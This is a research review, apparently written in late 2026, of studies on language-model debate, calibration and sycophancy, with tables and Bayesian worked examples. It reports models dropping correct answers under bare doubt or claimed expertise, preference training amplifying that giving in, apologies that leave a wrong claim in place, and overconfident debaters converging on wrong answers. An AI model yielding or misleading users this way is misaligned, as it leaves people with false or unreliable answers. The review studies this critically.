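Timing can't explain the averages, though. If a debater's bets were well calibrated, their average over many debates would equal the share of debates it won, whatever it had read before betting. Averaged over both sides, that share is always 50%, so the final bets averaged about 33 points too high. This conclusion doesn't depend on knowing who won, which matters because the AI judges sometimes reached different verdicts on the same debate.

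Another objection is that the experimenters assigned the sides, so a bet measures confidence in winning, not in being right. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models persuade better when the assigned side matches what they already believe, so a well-calibrated debater would bet less on a side it rejects. Assigning sides doesn't justify the inflated average bet, but it means the experiment can't show whether a model would refuse to give up its own factual answer.

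Assigned roles can also make models look more stubborn than they are. In *12 Angry AI Agents*, Ersoz (2026) cast GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout as the jurors of the film *12 Angry Men*, and 17 of 18 juries failed to reach a verdict. The prompts gave every juror biases and arguments, and in most runs a starting vote, so a juror that never changed its vote was partly following instructions. When the prompt also told jurors to weigh all the evidence fairly, Llama's vote changes rose from 2 to 6 per run, while GPT-4o's stayed at 1. Each condition had only three runs, so this is weak evidence about either model.

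The most serious gap in the policy debates is the lack of a control in which a model writes its three speeches without an opponent. By the last bet, the prompt contained three speeches by the debater in favour of its own side. In the latitude experiment, Gemma's confidence rose by 21 points just from seeing its own one-word answer. The debater's own speeches may therefore have raised its confidence, while the opponent's arguments had no effect or even lowered it by a smaller amount. In a further run, Prasad and Nguyen told debaters to consider how the opponent could win as well as how they could. That cut the rise to 3 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%, but the final bets were still 20 points too high.

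### What does debate add to thinking again?

A group of debating models produces more answers than a single model answering once, gives each model a chance to revise, and takes a vote. Any of these can raise accuracy even if no model reads another's argument. To measure what the arguments add, researchers need a control in which the same models get the same questions and the same number of rounds but never see one another's answers. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), for instance, uses a control prompt that shows a model its previous answer and asks it to reconsider, and a separate condition that shows the model its peers' positions.

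Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Cost of Consensus*, used this control with ten copies of a small model. In the debate condition, each copy read the other nine's answers and reasoning, revised its own answer twice, and then voted. In another condition, the copies revised alone before voting. A third condition replaced the peers' reasoning with reasoning about unrelated problems, to test whether a longer prompt alone mattered. The questions came from GSM-Hard, which has school math problems with unusually large numbers, and MMLU-Hard, which has difficult science, logic and accounting questions.

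| Test and model | One answer | Debate | Revising alone | Unrelated reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5 7B | 25.6% | 58.8% | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 24.7% | 20.7% | 48.3% | 31.3% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 39.3% | 41.0% | 40.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5 7B | 57.3% | 60.7% | 66.7% | 65.0% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral 3 8B | 53.7% | 62.0% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Llama 3.1 8B | 46.0% | 45.0% | 47.7% | 43.7% |

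Revising alone beat debate in all six rows, though the differences for Llama could be chance. Debate also used two to three times as many tokens. Qwen's accuracy on GSM-Hard more than doubled after debate, but it rose slightly more when Qwen revised alone, and more still when Qwen read about other problems. Every condition left the models extremely overconfident, and debate made their stated confidence worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

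The debate format may explain part of this. The copies saw only about the first 140 tokens of each peer's reasoning, with the most confident peer first, so the step needed to check an argument may have been cut off. Debate hurt Ministral's results most on GSM-Hard, where copies with the right answer gave it up 70% of the time after reading their peers' responses.

In a larger set of experiments, debate did slightly better than thinking alone. Li, Liu and Yuen (2026), in *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, recorded 6,925 debates, each among three copies of one model, on the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro. In the 6,525 debates that used locally run open models, debate corrected 804 wrong majorities and overturned 251 right ones, so accuracy rose by 8.5 percentage points. That figure has no control, but a follow-up compared debate with private revision, starting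 both from the same saved first answers. In all 11 tests of models that reason before answering, debate ended with more right answers than private revision, and in seven the difference was statistically significant.

Most of that advantage seems to come from breaking ties. Three copies that revise privately may end with three different answers, which leaves the group undecided. Across 12 multiple-choice settings, private revision was 1.4 to 4.8 points less accurate than debate when a tie counted as wrong. When Li and colleagues gave each tie the score expected from picking one of the tied answers at random, private revision ranged from 1.6 points worse than debate to 0.4 points better. The copies that debated were more likely to settle on an answer, which is useful but different from finding errors in one another's reasoning.

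A test must also be hard enough to leave room for improvement. On the mathematics task in *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026), most of the models scored at least 97% alone, so the results can't show whether debate helps. Even Qwen3 0.6B, a tiny model, scored 97% alone and 100% after either a debate or a vote over nine separate attempts.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Debate may barely change accuracy but still change how strongly agreement between models indicates that an answer is correct. *Who Convinced Whom?* (Batra, Thukral and colleagues, 2026) had three copies of a model answer a question, then debate it for three rounds. It compared the result with a majority vote on the first answers, and with three copies that each reflected alone for three rounds.

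| Model | Accuracy, debate compared with first vote | Unanimous wrong answers, debate compared with reflecting alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 9B | +1.2 points | +3.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.5 (may be chance) | +7.4 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | +1.2 | +3.6 |

The copies mostly adopted whichever answer was already ahead. When a group started split two against one and ended unanimous, it settled on the majority's answer in 73 to 83% of cases. In longer debates of twelve rounds, 94 to 99% of the groups that had disagreed at first became unanimous, compared with about 36% when the copies reflected alone.

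Batra and colleagues also estimated how many independent voters the three copies were worth, using the formula

effective voters = 3 / (1 + 2ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between one copy being right and another being right. If the copies err independently, ρ is 0 and they count as three voters. If they are always right or wrong together, ρ is 1 and they count as one. After twelve rounds of debate on questions that had divided them, the copies were worth 1.02 to 1.07 voters, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 after reflecting alone.

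How much confidence agreement justifies depends on how independent the answers are. Suppose a user has no view on a two-option question, and three models that are each right 70% of the time agree on A. If they answered independently, Bayes' rule makes A about 93% likely. If their answers are so correlated that they count as only one vote, A is 70% likely. Neither the user nor a model reading its peers' answers can tell which case applies from the final answers alone.

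Debaters influence each other through the reasons they give as well as through their votes. Batra and colleagues showed Qwen a disagreeing peer's message with either the reasoning or the answer removed. The reasoning alone shifted Qwen's log-odds towards the peer's answer by 1.31, compared with 0.59 for the answer alone. But copies of one model are likely to find the same reasoning plausible, even when it is wrong.

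### When an argument corrects a confident mistake

The most encouraging results come from two different models working on questions with checkable reasoning. In *CRAwDAD*, Qwen3 32B and a 32B version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 10,112 yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. One model, picked at random, answered first and the other criticised its reasoning. If they disagreed, each could defend its answer or change it, and neither was assigned a side.

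In one example, talent and hard work both help students get into elite institutions, and among admitted students the two have a correlation of −0.66. Asked whether talent affects how hard students work, DeepSeek first answers yes, treating the correlation as proof. Qwen replies that an admitted student with less talent must usually have worked harder to get in, so selection alone produces the correlation. This gives DeepSeek an argument to check, which a bare "no" would not have done, and DeepSeek accepts it and correctly changes its answer to no.

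Over all the questions, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 87.5% for DeepSeek and from 84.2% to 89.4% for Qwen. Part of DeepSeek's gain comes from having a better partner, since always taking Qwen's first answer would have scored 84.2%. After debate, both models scored 3 to 5 points above that. There was no control in which the models thought again alone, so even this smaller gain may not all come from the arguments.

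Debate also corrected 577 wrong answers that the first speaker had given with more than 90% confidence. So debate can correct even a highly confident model, at least when its opponent can point to a specific flaw. The prompt had told the first speaker to be confident, which may have increased the number of confident errors.

Debate did less to correct the models' confidence than their answers. The models were generally as sure of their wrong first answers as of their right ones. Those that defended an answer lost no confidence, and those that changed their minds often became much surer of the new answer than they had been of the old one. Some of that rise is reasonable, since the changes were usually from wrong answers to right ones.

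In *CRAwDAD*, more confident opponents were also more persuasive. Hussain and Nielbo found that peers who declared themselves certain without giving a real argument were less so. The opponents in *CRAwDAD* gave a written critique along with their confidence, and the more confident critiques may have been better. But a model might also respond to the confidence number itself, which would be a mistake when that number is a poor guide to who is right. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) notes that even if debaters state well-calibrated confidence, the others may ignore it or use it badly.

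### Do people learn more from a debate than models do?

Two models can also debate before a judge who knows less than they do. Researchers hope this will let people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argue opposite answers to questions about ten little-known topics in science and technology. They tested whether 507 people and several weaker models, acting as judges, could pick the right answer. By design, about half the people began with a false belief about the general topic, such as that supersonic airliners never existed.

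The table gives accuracy before and after reading a debate, for people and for models with no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma are clearly larger than chance would explain. People started out much less accurate than the models, so they had far more room to improve, and after the debate they were still less accurate than every model except Gemma. This weakens the suggestion in the paper's title that people are better judges of debate. Debate most clearly harmed Gemma, which answered most questions correctly beforehand but did about as well as a coin toss afterward.

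To test models that start with wrong beliefs, Carro and colleagues also instructed some models to hold a false general belief. Under that instruction, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 3.5% to 20.2% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13.1% to 8.1%. A model told to hold a false belief may not respond like a model that really holds one.

The study compares debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge asks it questions. People's accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8% under consultancy, so hearing both sides seems to matter. But the final accuracies of the two groups differ by only 9 points, and judging from the percentages, each group probably had fewer than a hundred people. The study also had no group that reconsidered its answers without hearing arguments. On a two-option question, random changes of mind move accuracy towards 50%,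 which could account for up to 9 of the 16 points that people gained from debate.

The same study measured people's confidence after a debate, which is rarely done. People were right 61% of the time overall, and 75% of the time when they were at least 85% sure. They were still overconfident, but their more confident judgments were more likely to be right.

Letting the judges talk afterwards barely changed people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Among models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% on panels of seven judges drawn from different models, but not on panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, where it went from 50.9% to 48.1%. Among the copies, a judge in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong one 8.6% of the time. On the mixed panels, a judge in the minority abandoned a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the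 time. The mixed judges also had different personas, so the use of different models may not fully explain the results.

### Debates among newer models

*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) tested the newest models in any of these debates. GPT-5.6 Luna, Terra and Sol and the open models Qwen3.8 27B and Inkling debated 50 survey questions about political and social issues. In every arrangement, they ended with the option they started with in more than 92% of cases. Many of the debaters agreed from the start, which makes that figure less surprising, so Qian also secretly instructed one debater to oppose the other's main conclusion. Debaters who faced this opposition changed their option 7.7% of the time, compared with 6.4% in the ordinary debates.

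Tone had a much larger effect on what the models wrote. They reported strong agreement in 71 to 96% of replies when told to look for common ground, compared with 10 to 19% when told to challenge each other. A reader of the transcripts could easily mistake this agreement for a change of mind.

The two open models' answers moved so little because the models became much more confident once their prompts contained the opening statements, including their own. Before the debate, Qwen gave an average token probability of 46% to the option it went on to choose. With the opening statements in the prompt, that rose to 93%. Inkling's rose from 78% to 99%. A peer's disagreement then raised Qwen's probability by only 3 points and lowered Inkling's by about 1 point. The initial jump looks like choice-supportive bias, though some of it may be legitimate, because the opening statements also gave reasons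 and the models had no time to think before their probabilities were measured.

Opinion questions have no right answer, so keeping an option can't count as an error. Li and colleagues recorded debates on questions that do have one, and their models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini. Claude changed its answers about as often as Llama 3.1 8B, but its groups lost 2.2% of their correct majorities, compared with 8.5% for Llama's. Groups of GPT-5.4 mini lost one correct majority in 200 debates. The stronger models therefore seem better at judging which arguments to accept, although they also started with more right answers and were probably surer of them. None of these studies measures how the confidence of a leading model from late 2026 changes when it debates a question with a right answer.

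Qian suggests giving debaters different information or tools, because models with the same prompt and similar training seldom offer each other anything new. In one of the few exchanges where a model changed its position, its opponent had pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the model hadn't considered.

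## What does a model do when the user disagrees?

A user can disagree with a chatbot by asking "Are you sure?" without giving a reason, by claiming to be an expert, or by offering an argument. Bare doubt is weak evidence that an answer is wrong. A claim of expertise is stronger evidence if it is true, and the model can check an argument. Many tests of sycophancy mix the three, so they can't show which one changed the model's answer.

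### Doubt without reasons

In November 2026 UNESCO and University College London released a study of chatbots and climate science. The researchers took answers that 15 models had got right and challenged them, first with plain disagreement, then with claims of expertise, and then with invented evidence. Every model abandoned some correct answers, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026), and some ended up denying that carbon dioxide is the main driver of climate change. Das (2026) reports in *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points under sustained pressure.

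About eight in ten of the changed answers changed at the first disagreement, before the user had offered any credentials or evidence. If that share applies to the whole drop, plain disagreement accounts for about 25 to 28 points of it. Credentials and evidence might still matter a lot, because the researchers tried them only on answers the model had kept after the first challenge. A fair comparison has to apply each kind of pressure separately to the same answers.

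In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) had four models answer 200 mathematics and reasoning problems. They then continued each conversation in two separate versions, replying "Are you sure?" in one and "You are wrong!" in the other. They sent both replies whether or not the answer was right, and neither reply suggested another answer. These percentages come from their counts.

| Model | Right answers lost, "Are you sure?" | Right answers lost, "You are wrong!" | Wrong answers corrected, "Are you sure?" | Wrong answers corrected, "You are wrong!" |
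|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 8% | 23% | 35% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7% | 71% | 14% | 16% |
| GPT-5.2 | 54% | 23% | 9% | 16% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8% | 19% | 9% | 14% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly kept its right answers when the user expressed doubt but dropped most of them when the user flatly contradicted it. GPT-5.2 did the reverse. A general tendency to yield can't explain both patterns. The models may have learned different responses to particular phrases, but it is hard to be sure because each challenge was tested with only one wording.

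Some loss of confidence would have been reasonable. Suppose a model is 65% sure of an answer, and users say "You are wrong!" to 80% of wrong answers and 20% of right ones. After that objection, the model should be about 32% sure of its answer. But the user hasn't supplied a replacement, so the model should change its answer only if it can find one that is more than 32% likely. Claude gave up 93 right answers and corrected 11 wrong ones, so it mostly didn't find better answers.

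Saadat and Nemzer also asked models to rate their confidence from 1 to 100, adding the number to a model's score if the answer was right and subtracting it if the answer was wrong. Gemini got the highest score, 13,795, which they take as a sign of good calibration. But a model with Gemini's accuracy would have scored 13,800 by claiming 100% confidence every time, so the score can't be used to distinguish good calibration from extreme overconfidence.

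The University of Arizona's *Study* (2026) describes tests in which users repeated false statements to seven older models, including GPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, over longer conversations. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to reaffirm the misinformation and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. All seven were more vulnerable on obscure topics, presumably because they had less knowledge with which to check the user's claims. Some models accepted a false statement at one point in the conversation and rejected it at another.

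### When the user cites an expert

*Wavering Oracles* (Nee, Zhong and Ni, 2026) compared three kinds of pressure on 600 four-option questions. In separate follow-ups to the same first answer, the user expressed doubt, reported that an expert or textbook disagreed, or named a particular wrong option. The table shows how often three small models gave up right answers. Its first two columns are calculated from differences the paper reports.

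| Model | Doubt | An expert or textbook disagrees | The user names a wrong option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 9.5% | 8.9% | 24.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 33.2% | 69.7% | 49.9% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 11.4% | 21.3% | 100% |

Gemma yielded most to authority, while Qwen responded to an expert's disagreement much as it did to a user's doubt. SmolLM3 adopted whatever option the user named, right or wrong. These models had to answer with a single letter and couldn't reason first, so these results may not carry over to ordinary chats.

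Nee and colleagues also reanalysed published results for seven larger or older models. GPT-4o-mini gave up only 3.9% of its right answers when the user named a wrong option. But only about 38% of its right answers survived all three kinds of pressure, so doubt or an appeal to authority must have overturned at least 58%. A test that used only wrong suggestions would have made this model look very firm. Perhaps a named option is easier to resist than vague doubt because it gives the model something specific to reject.

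A source's authority should count for less when its evidence is poor. *Confident but Conflicted* (Qi and Lerman, 2026) varied authority and evidence independently. Four models rated their agreement with 12 health claims on a seven-point scale, then read a counter-claim from one of four sources, ranging from an anonymous Reddit user to the World Health Organization. The counter-claim came with one of four levels of evidence, from a small pilot study to a large randomized trial. Even when the evidence was weak, a more authoritative source shifted the models' ratings more.

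That is reasonable up to a point, since the World Health Organization is usually more reliable than an anonymous stranger. Qi and Lerman didn't calculate how far the models should have moved, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the models gave authority too much weight. Each model also wrote its own counter-claims, so a model that moved further may have done so because its counter-claims were more persuasive.

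Qi and Lerman conclude that all four models were nearly immune to persuasion on clearly false claims, but their measure makes the shifts in rating look smaller than they were. They number the levels of authority and evidence from 1 to 4, divide each shift by the product of the two numbers, and average the results. A model that moved one full point in all 16 combinations would score only 0.27. On clearly false claims, Llama 3.3 70B scored almost that much, 0.26. Qwen3.5 9B scored 0.02, so "nearly immune" is accurate for that model.

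The models moved further on claims that were broadly reasonable but stated in overly absolute terms. Llama scored 0.73 on these. Softening such a claim when someone objects is often an improvement, so a large shift here isn't necessarily a fault.

### Arguments for a wrong answer

In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tried to remove social pressure and keep only the argument. They had a model write a case for a wrong option on an MMLU question. In a new session, the model answered the question and, if it was right, was shown that case. The message contained only the words "However, this reasoning supports another choice as correct" and the argument, with no opinion from the user. In a second version, the message also said that the model itself had written the argument earlier. The table shows how often seven models gave up their right answers.

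| Model | Anonymous argument | Argument labelled as the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 64.3% | 83.0% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 17.5% | 20.3% |

The researchers turned off the models' separate reasoning modes, though the models could still discuss the argument in their replies. GPT-5.1 and the Qwen models might yield less often with those modes on.

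The label in the last column should make no difference, because a model's own earlier argument is no more likely to be sound than the same argument from someone else. In the latitude experiment, seeing its own answer made Gemma defend it. Here the same kind of label was on the opposing argument, so it made models more willing to abandon their answers.

On average, ten-sentence arguments overturned 50.2% of right answers and one-sentence arguments overturned 48.4%, but the effect of length differed between models. The two smaller Qwen models gave in about 10 percentage points more often to the longest arguments, while the three firmest models gave in slightly less often, though that decrease could be chance. A longer argument gives a model more reasons to change its answer but also more steps in which to find a mistake.

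How often a wrong argument succeeds also depends on the subject. Averaged over the models, wrong arguments succeeded 20.9% of the time in elementary mathematics and 80.8% on moral disputes. A model can check an argument about arithmetic by doing the calculation, but it is much easier to make a plausible case for the wrong answer to a moral question.

Some of the answer changes that Nikeghbal and colleagues attribute to arguments may have come from the introductory sentence or from instability in the models' answers. That sentence hints that another option is correct, and they didn't test it without an argument. They also didn't measure how often the models changed their answers when simply asked again.

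Other evidence also suggests that models are persuaded partly by the conversational setting. Nikeghbal and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and Khashabi in which models often deferred to a counterargument during a conversation, even when they could identify the correct response if shown both side by side. Similarly, a model that often refuses to write wrong arguments may still accept them. Llama 3.1 8B refused to write 41% of the wrong arguments the researchers requested, more than any other model, but accepted nearly all of the ones it later read.

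### How training can reward giving in

Preference training is a likely cause. Saadat and Nemzer describe a 2023 study by Sharma and colleagues in which human raters sometimes preferred a wrong but agreeable answer to a correct one. The scoring models that developers train to predict people's preferences also sometimes scored the wrong but agreeable answer higher. Training a language model to satisfy those preferences made it less truthful.

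"Sometimes" may be enough, because training can amplify a small preference. In the standard method, the scoring model gives two replies the same score if raters are equally likely to prefer either. If raters prefer one of them with probability p, its score is higher by ln(p/(1 − p)). The language model then learns to get high scores, with a penalty for moving away from its earlier behaviour. If β is the strength of that penalty, a fully trained model that chooses between two replies has

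odds of giving in after training = odds before × exp(score difference / β)

Suppose a user wrongly objects to a correct answer, and raters prefer the reply that gives in over the truthful one in 55% of comparisons. The two replies' scores differ by only 0.20, but with β = 0.1, optimal training raises the odds of giving in more than sevenfold. A model that gave in 20% of the time before training would then do so 65% of the time. If raters instead preferred the truthful reply in 55% of comparisons, the same training would cut the rate to about 3%. Real training rarely reaches this optimum, but the example shows why a slight bias in the ratings can have a large effect.

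Training models to be warm may have a similar effect. Nee and colleagues cite a controlled study in which warmer behaviour led models to validate more of users' incorrect beliefs. Raters who like a considerate tone may also reward false concessions, because the two often appear in the same reply.

The experiments on user pushback don't test these explanations directly. Saadat and Nemzer say that training for user approval makes Claude give in when contradicted, but they tested only the finished model. Giving the same challenges to a model before and after preference training would show how much that training contributed.

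### When the user is right

A model can also hold too firmly to a wrong answer. Nee and colleagues tested this by naming the right option after a model had given a wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini accepted only 31.6% of these corrections, and Llama 4 Maverick accepted 43.4%. Claude 3.5 Haiku accepted 99.8%, but it also gave up 47.6% of its right answers when the user named a wrong option.

Models may refuse valid corrections partly because the corrections come from the user rather than from the model itself. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and Von Der Wense found that models were significantly more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. They attribute this partly to the chat format, which marks each piece of text as coming from the user or the model.

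It can be hard to notice when a model refuses to change its answer, because models are polite about it. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) challenged 14 models' answers to questions of fact, explanation and advice. Another model classified the 32,340 replies, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. The models validated the user in 85% of replies, for instance by apologising or agreeing that the user had a point, but they kept their original claim unchanged in 65%. When they explicitly apologised, they still kept the claim 59% of the time, compared with 68% when they didn't apologise.

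An apology that leaves the answer unchanged is only a little confusing if the answer was right. But if it was wrong, the user may take the apology for a correction and miss the remaining error. The study can't show how often that happens, since about 96% of the models' first answers to factual questions were right. A program that counts apologies as changes of mind would also greatly overstate how often models give in.

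Four of the seven models in the University of Arizona tests corrected their errors every time they got a second chance. That alone doesn't show good judgment, because a model that accepts every suggestion, as SmolLM3 did, would also score 100%.

### How much should a model defer?

The answer depends on how often the user is right. Suppose a user answers each question independently of the model and objects only when their answers differ. The table applies the rates from Nee and colleagues to one user who is right 90% of the time and another who is right 30%. It assumes that a wrong model stays wrong when the user is also wrong.

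| Model | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the 90% user | Accuracy with the 30% user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 95% | 97% | 93% |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 95% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79% | 85% | 79% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 73% | 94% | 57% |

Claude 3.5 Haiku is much better than GPT-4o-mini for well-informed users and much worse for poorly informed ones. GPT-4o works well for both, accepting 79.9% of right suggestions and only 8.3% of wrong ones. It may be less confident in its wrong answers, like the graded model in the first section, or it may recognise the right option when a user suggests it.

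Users nearly always know more than the model about some subjects, such as what they meant by a question, what their own documents contain and what their doctor told them last week. They may also know about changes since the model's training, which helps because Full Fact often caught chatbots presenting outdated rules as current. If a model is 90% sure of a filing deadline and the user has a new official letter giving another date, the user might be right 95% of the time. If those are the only two possible dates, the model's confidence in its own date should fall to about 32%.

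Most pushback experiments leave out cases where the user has better information than the model, because researchers need questions with public, settled answers to grade the replies. A model trained only on those questions could learn to dismiss users who are better informed than it is.

Advice often has no single right answer. Alnasser and colleagues found that models referred the user to another authority, such as a doctor or lawyer, in 28% of replies about advice and 57% of those about health advice, compared with 6% for factual questions. Compared with the average for advice, models were 6.7 percentage points less likely to keep their recommendation when the user said they weren't qualified to advise, and 9.4 points more likely to keep it when the user challenged their evidence. Telling a model that it isn't qualified gives it no information about whether its recommendation is good, but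 it is a fair reason for the model to suggest a professional.

### Are the newest models firmer?

Some recent models rarely back down on easy questions. In the study by Alnasser and colleagues, GPT-5.2 abandoned its claim in only 0.8% of its replies. On the harder problems that Saadat and Nemzer used, the same model gave up 54% of its right answers after being asked "Are you sure?" The two studies measure somewhat different things, but a gap this large suggests that how firmly a model holds its answer, like how well it is calibrated, depends heavily on the difficulty of the question.

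Results from different years are harder to compare. Alnasser and colleagues cite a study first released in 2023 in which models reversed about 46% of their answers when asked a question like "Are you sure?" In Saadat and Nemzer's test, three of the four models lost 8% or fewer of their right answers after being asked "Are you sure?" The lower figure may not reflect progress, because the earlier study used different test questions and its figure includes answers that were wrong to begin with.

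*I Told ChatGPT I Was a Scientist* (Illingworth, 2026) describes the most recent test, an informal one. Illingworth held 27 conversations with ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about three false climate claims, using the same kinds of pressure as the UNESCO study. None of the models changed its answer at the first objection. Claude and Gemini began every reply by saying that the claim was still false. The free version of ChatGPT stopped calling the claim false in five of its nine conversations, four of them after Illingworth claimed to be a climate scientist.

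This looks firmer than the UNESCO results, but three claims is a very small sample, and no longer calling a claim false isn't the same as endorsing it. The UNESCO study can't resolve this because, as Illingworth points out, it doesn't report results separately for each of the 15 models.

Models also need to accept correct objections, and there is less evidence on whether recent ones still do. The results for Gemini 3 Pro are somewhat encouraging. When told "You are wrong!", it corrected 35% of its wrong answers and lost only 8% of its right ones. The written critiques described in the first section tested the same ability more directly, but on two fairly small open models. None of these experiments tested the flagship models of late 2026 on both sound and unsound objections from a user.

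Such a test would need questions that those models often get wrong. Alnasser and colleagues used 70 factual questions, and each model answered 96% of them correctly, which left only about three mistakes for a user to correct.

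## What happens inside a model when it is given someone else's answer?

A user asks a model for 4 × 28 + 15 and adds that a calculator shows 137. The right answer is 127. Without the suggestion, the model might have answered 127 or made the same mistake as the calculator. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, by Sebastien Kawada and Manolis Kellis of MIT, measures how a suggested answer combines with the probabilities a model assigned to the possible answers beforehand. The study covers twelve open models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, eight subjects and more than ten million trials. The prompts don't show the model an earlier answer of its own, so choice-supportive bias doesn't affect the results.

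### A formula for the new answer

Before anyone suggests anything, the model gives each possible answer some probability. Kawada and Kellis propose that a suggestion changes these probabilities as follows:

new probability of an answer ∝ (old probability)^w × boost

The boost is 1 for every answer except the proposed one, and the results are rescaled to add up to 100%. The power w sets how much the model's earlier view still counts. Under Bayes' rule, w is 1 and the boost depends only on the source.

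Suppose a model gives 90% to its own answer and 10% to another, and a source that is right 80% of the time proposes the other. With two options, the boost should be 0.8/0.2 = 4. Bayes' rule raises the odds on the proposed answer from 1/9 to 4/9, a probability of 31%, so the model should keep its own answer. With w = 0.4, the odds are

(1/9)^0.4 × 4 = 0.415 × 4 = 1.66

That is a probability of 62%, so the model adopts the proposed answer. A power of 0.4 makes a model that is 90% sure behave as if it were 71% sure.

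To estimate w, Kawada and Kellis recorded the probabilities a model gave to several wrong answers, then proposed each one to the model in turn. If one wrong answer starts 1 unit of log-odds above another, then under Bayes' rule it should also finish 1 unit higher after the same source proposes each one. In the nine models that did arithmetic problems, it finished only 0.20 to 0.65 units higher.

The table gives the power for five of these models, separately for answers from a user and from a tool. The last two columns show how often each model adopted the wrong answer it most often gave on its own, and how often it adopted other wrong answers about as far from the truth.

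| Model | Power, user | Power, tool | Adopts its usual wrong answer | Adopts another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.11 | 94% | 47% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.44 | 99% | 63% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.60 | 0.00 | 94% | 55% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.61 | 0.42 | 65% | 6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.44 | 0.33 | 97% | 66% |

All nine models had a lower power for tools than for users. Bayes' rule doesn't justify this difference. An answer from a more reliable source should get a bigger boost, but the source's reliability doesn't change the value of what the model had already worked out.

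A power below 1 may still help a model whose first probabilities are too extreme, because it makes them less extreme when new evidence arrives. Raising probabilities to a power has the same effect as dividing logits by a temperature, the standard remedy for overconfidence. The temperature of 3.3 that Kumaran and colleagues used for Gemma 3 12B in the latitude experiment corresponds to a power of 0.30. Discounting the arithmetic models' first probabilities was reasonable, because on 77 to 96% of the problems that allowed the comparison, the models had given their usual wrong answer a higher probability than the right one.

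The latitude experiment corrected the model's confidence first, so a low power there would be a real error. Suppose Gemma 3 12B used a power of 0.4 and also moved an extra 0.5 units of log-odds towards the advisor's answer. It would then be equally likely to switch or stay at 78% confidence when the advisor's accuracy was 50%, at 91% when it was 60%, and at 97% when it was 70%. The measured levels were 77%, 92% and 96%. Two adjustable numbers can fit three measurements fairly easily, so the match is only suggestive.

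The same two numbers would also help explain why Gemma overreacted to disagreement but not to agreement. A low power always pulls confidence towards 50%. This pull adds to the extra push when the advisor disagrees and offsets it when the advisor agrees. If Gemma starts at 80% and the advisor has 70% accuracy, disagreement takes Gemma to 31%, whereas Bayes' rule gives 63%. Agreement takes it to 87%, close to the correct 90%.

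### Which suggestions do the most damage?

The formula predicts that a wrong answer is more persuasive if the model already found it plausible, and the table's last two columns confirm this. This isn't a fault in itself, because a Bayesian reader would also be easier to persuade of something it half believed. A power below 1 weakens the effect.

Two sources with the same error rate can mislead a model to very different degrees. Suppose a tool is wrong on 20 of 100 problems. Gemma 4 31B adopts about 13 of those errors if they are ones it tends to make itself, but only about one if they have nothing in common with its own. Copies of one model tend to make the same errors, which may be one reason why debates between them so often end in agreement on a wrong answer.

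The formula also predicts that the same evidence can help a weak model and harm a strong one. A wrong suggestion close to the right answer raised the share of correct answers from 0.4% to 15.6% on problems that models almost never solved alone, but cut it from 76.3% to 22.4% on problems they usually solved. The suggestion probably helped on hard problems because it also boosts nearby numbers, including the right one. Kawada and Kellis measured such a spillover, so the formula is only approximate for answers that nobody proposed.

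Whether a source is worth consulting therefore depends on who consults it. Let G be the model's accuracy alone, P₊ its accuracy after a right suggestion and P₋ its accuracy after a wrong one. Consulting the source raises accuracy if the source is right more often than

(G − P₋) / (P₊ − P₋)

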